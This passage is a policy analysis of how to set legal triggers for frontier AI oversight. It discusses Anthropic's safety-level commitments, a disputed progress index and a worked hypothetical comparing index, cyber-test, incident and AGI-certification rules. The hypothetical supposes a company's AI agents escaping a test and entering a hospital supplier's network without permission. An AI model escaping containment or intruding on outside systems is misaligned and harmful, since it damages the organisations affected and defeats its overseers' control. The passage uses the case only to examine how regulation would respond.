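A 2025 dispute shows how companies can change domain thresholds. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes Anthropic's 2023 promise about its AI Safety Levels, which are increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic said it would define the fourth level, including warning-sign tests, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in October 2024 and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. A legislature could prevent this kind of change by fixing the thresholds in law, but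 it would then be slower to correct a bad one.

Anthropic's research index was in dispute in November 2026. In a stock-market filing quoted by Hyperdimensional, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already crossed it, according to thezvi. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

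A company in Anthropic's position has reasons to push the index in either direction. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Reporting fast progress might impress investors, and reporting slow progress might keep regulators away. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details could give competitors a road map for going faster.

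Spending can also distort the index. METR did not attribute the speed-up to training computation, but Hyperdimensional replies that companies have also greatly expanded the computing power they use to run models, and these models now write code and design experiments. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a company that doubled its progress by running twice as many AI assistants had crossed the threshold.

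The index could also lose its meaning over time. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of a "better" AI. After several generations, a score based on the original definition might be a poor measure of what the systems could do.

### One company and four triggers

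Suppose a company in Bloc A already makes AI progress at 1.2 times its old pace, and the pace doubles every eight months. Lawmakers are considering four rules:

- Under the index rule, the company must notify a regulator at 1.5 times the old pace, admit inspectors at 2 times, and get approval for each large training run at 3 times.
- Under the domain rule, it must limit access to any model that breaks into three of ten well-defended test networks.
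- Under the incident rule, it must suspend its agents' internet access if they enter an outside organisation's network without permission.
- Under the AGI rule, an expert panel must certify that a system outperforms typical professionals in 90% of desk jobs before any duties begin.

The company's model passes the cyber test in month 8. In month 13 a group of its agents escapes from a test and enters a hospital supplier's network. A system meets the AGI standard in month 19, and the panel takes three months to certify it.

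| Trigger | Month | Pace of progress | Total progress, in months at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index reaches 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 times | 3.5 |
| Index reaches 2 | 6 | 2 times | 9 |
| Cyber threshold | 8 | 2.4 times | 14 |
| Index reaches 3 | 11 | 3 times | 21 |
| Hospital supplier incident | 13 | 3.7 times | 29 |
| Panel certifies AGI | 22 | 8.1 times | 79 |

By the time the AGI rule takes effect, the company has made progress that would have taken more than six years at the old pace. It makes about 21 months' worth while the panel deliberates.

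The order would change with different assumptions. A careless company with a mediocre model might cause an incident in its first month. A company that specialised in biology could cross a weapons threshold without speeding up AI research, so the index would stay flat. If the company in the example understated its index, the regulator might hear nothing until the cyber test in month 8.

Bloc B would see much less than the regulator. Unless Bloc A shared the index or the test results, the hospital supplier's complaint in month 13 could be the first public sign that anything had changed. If the agents had stayed inside their test, Bloc B might have learned nothing until the panel announced AGI in month 22.
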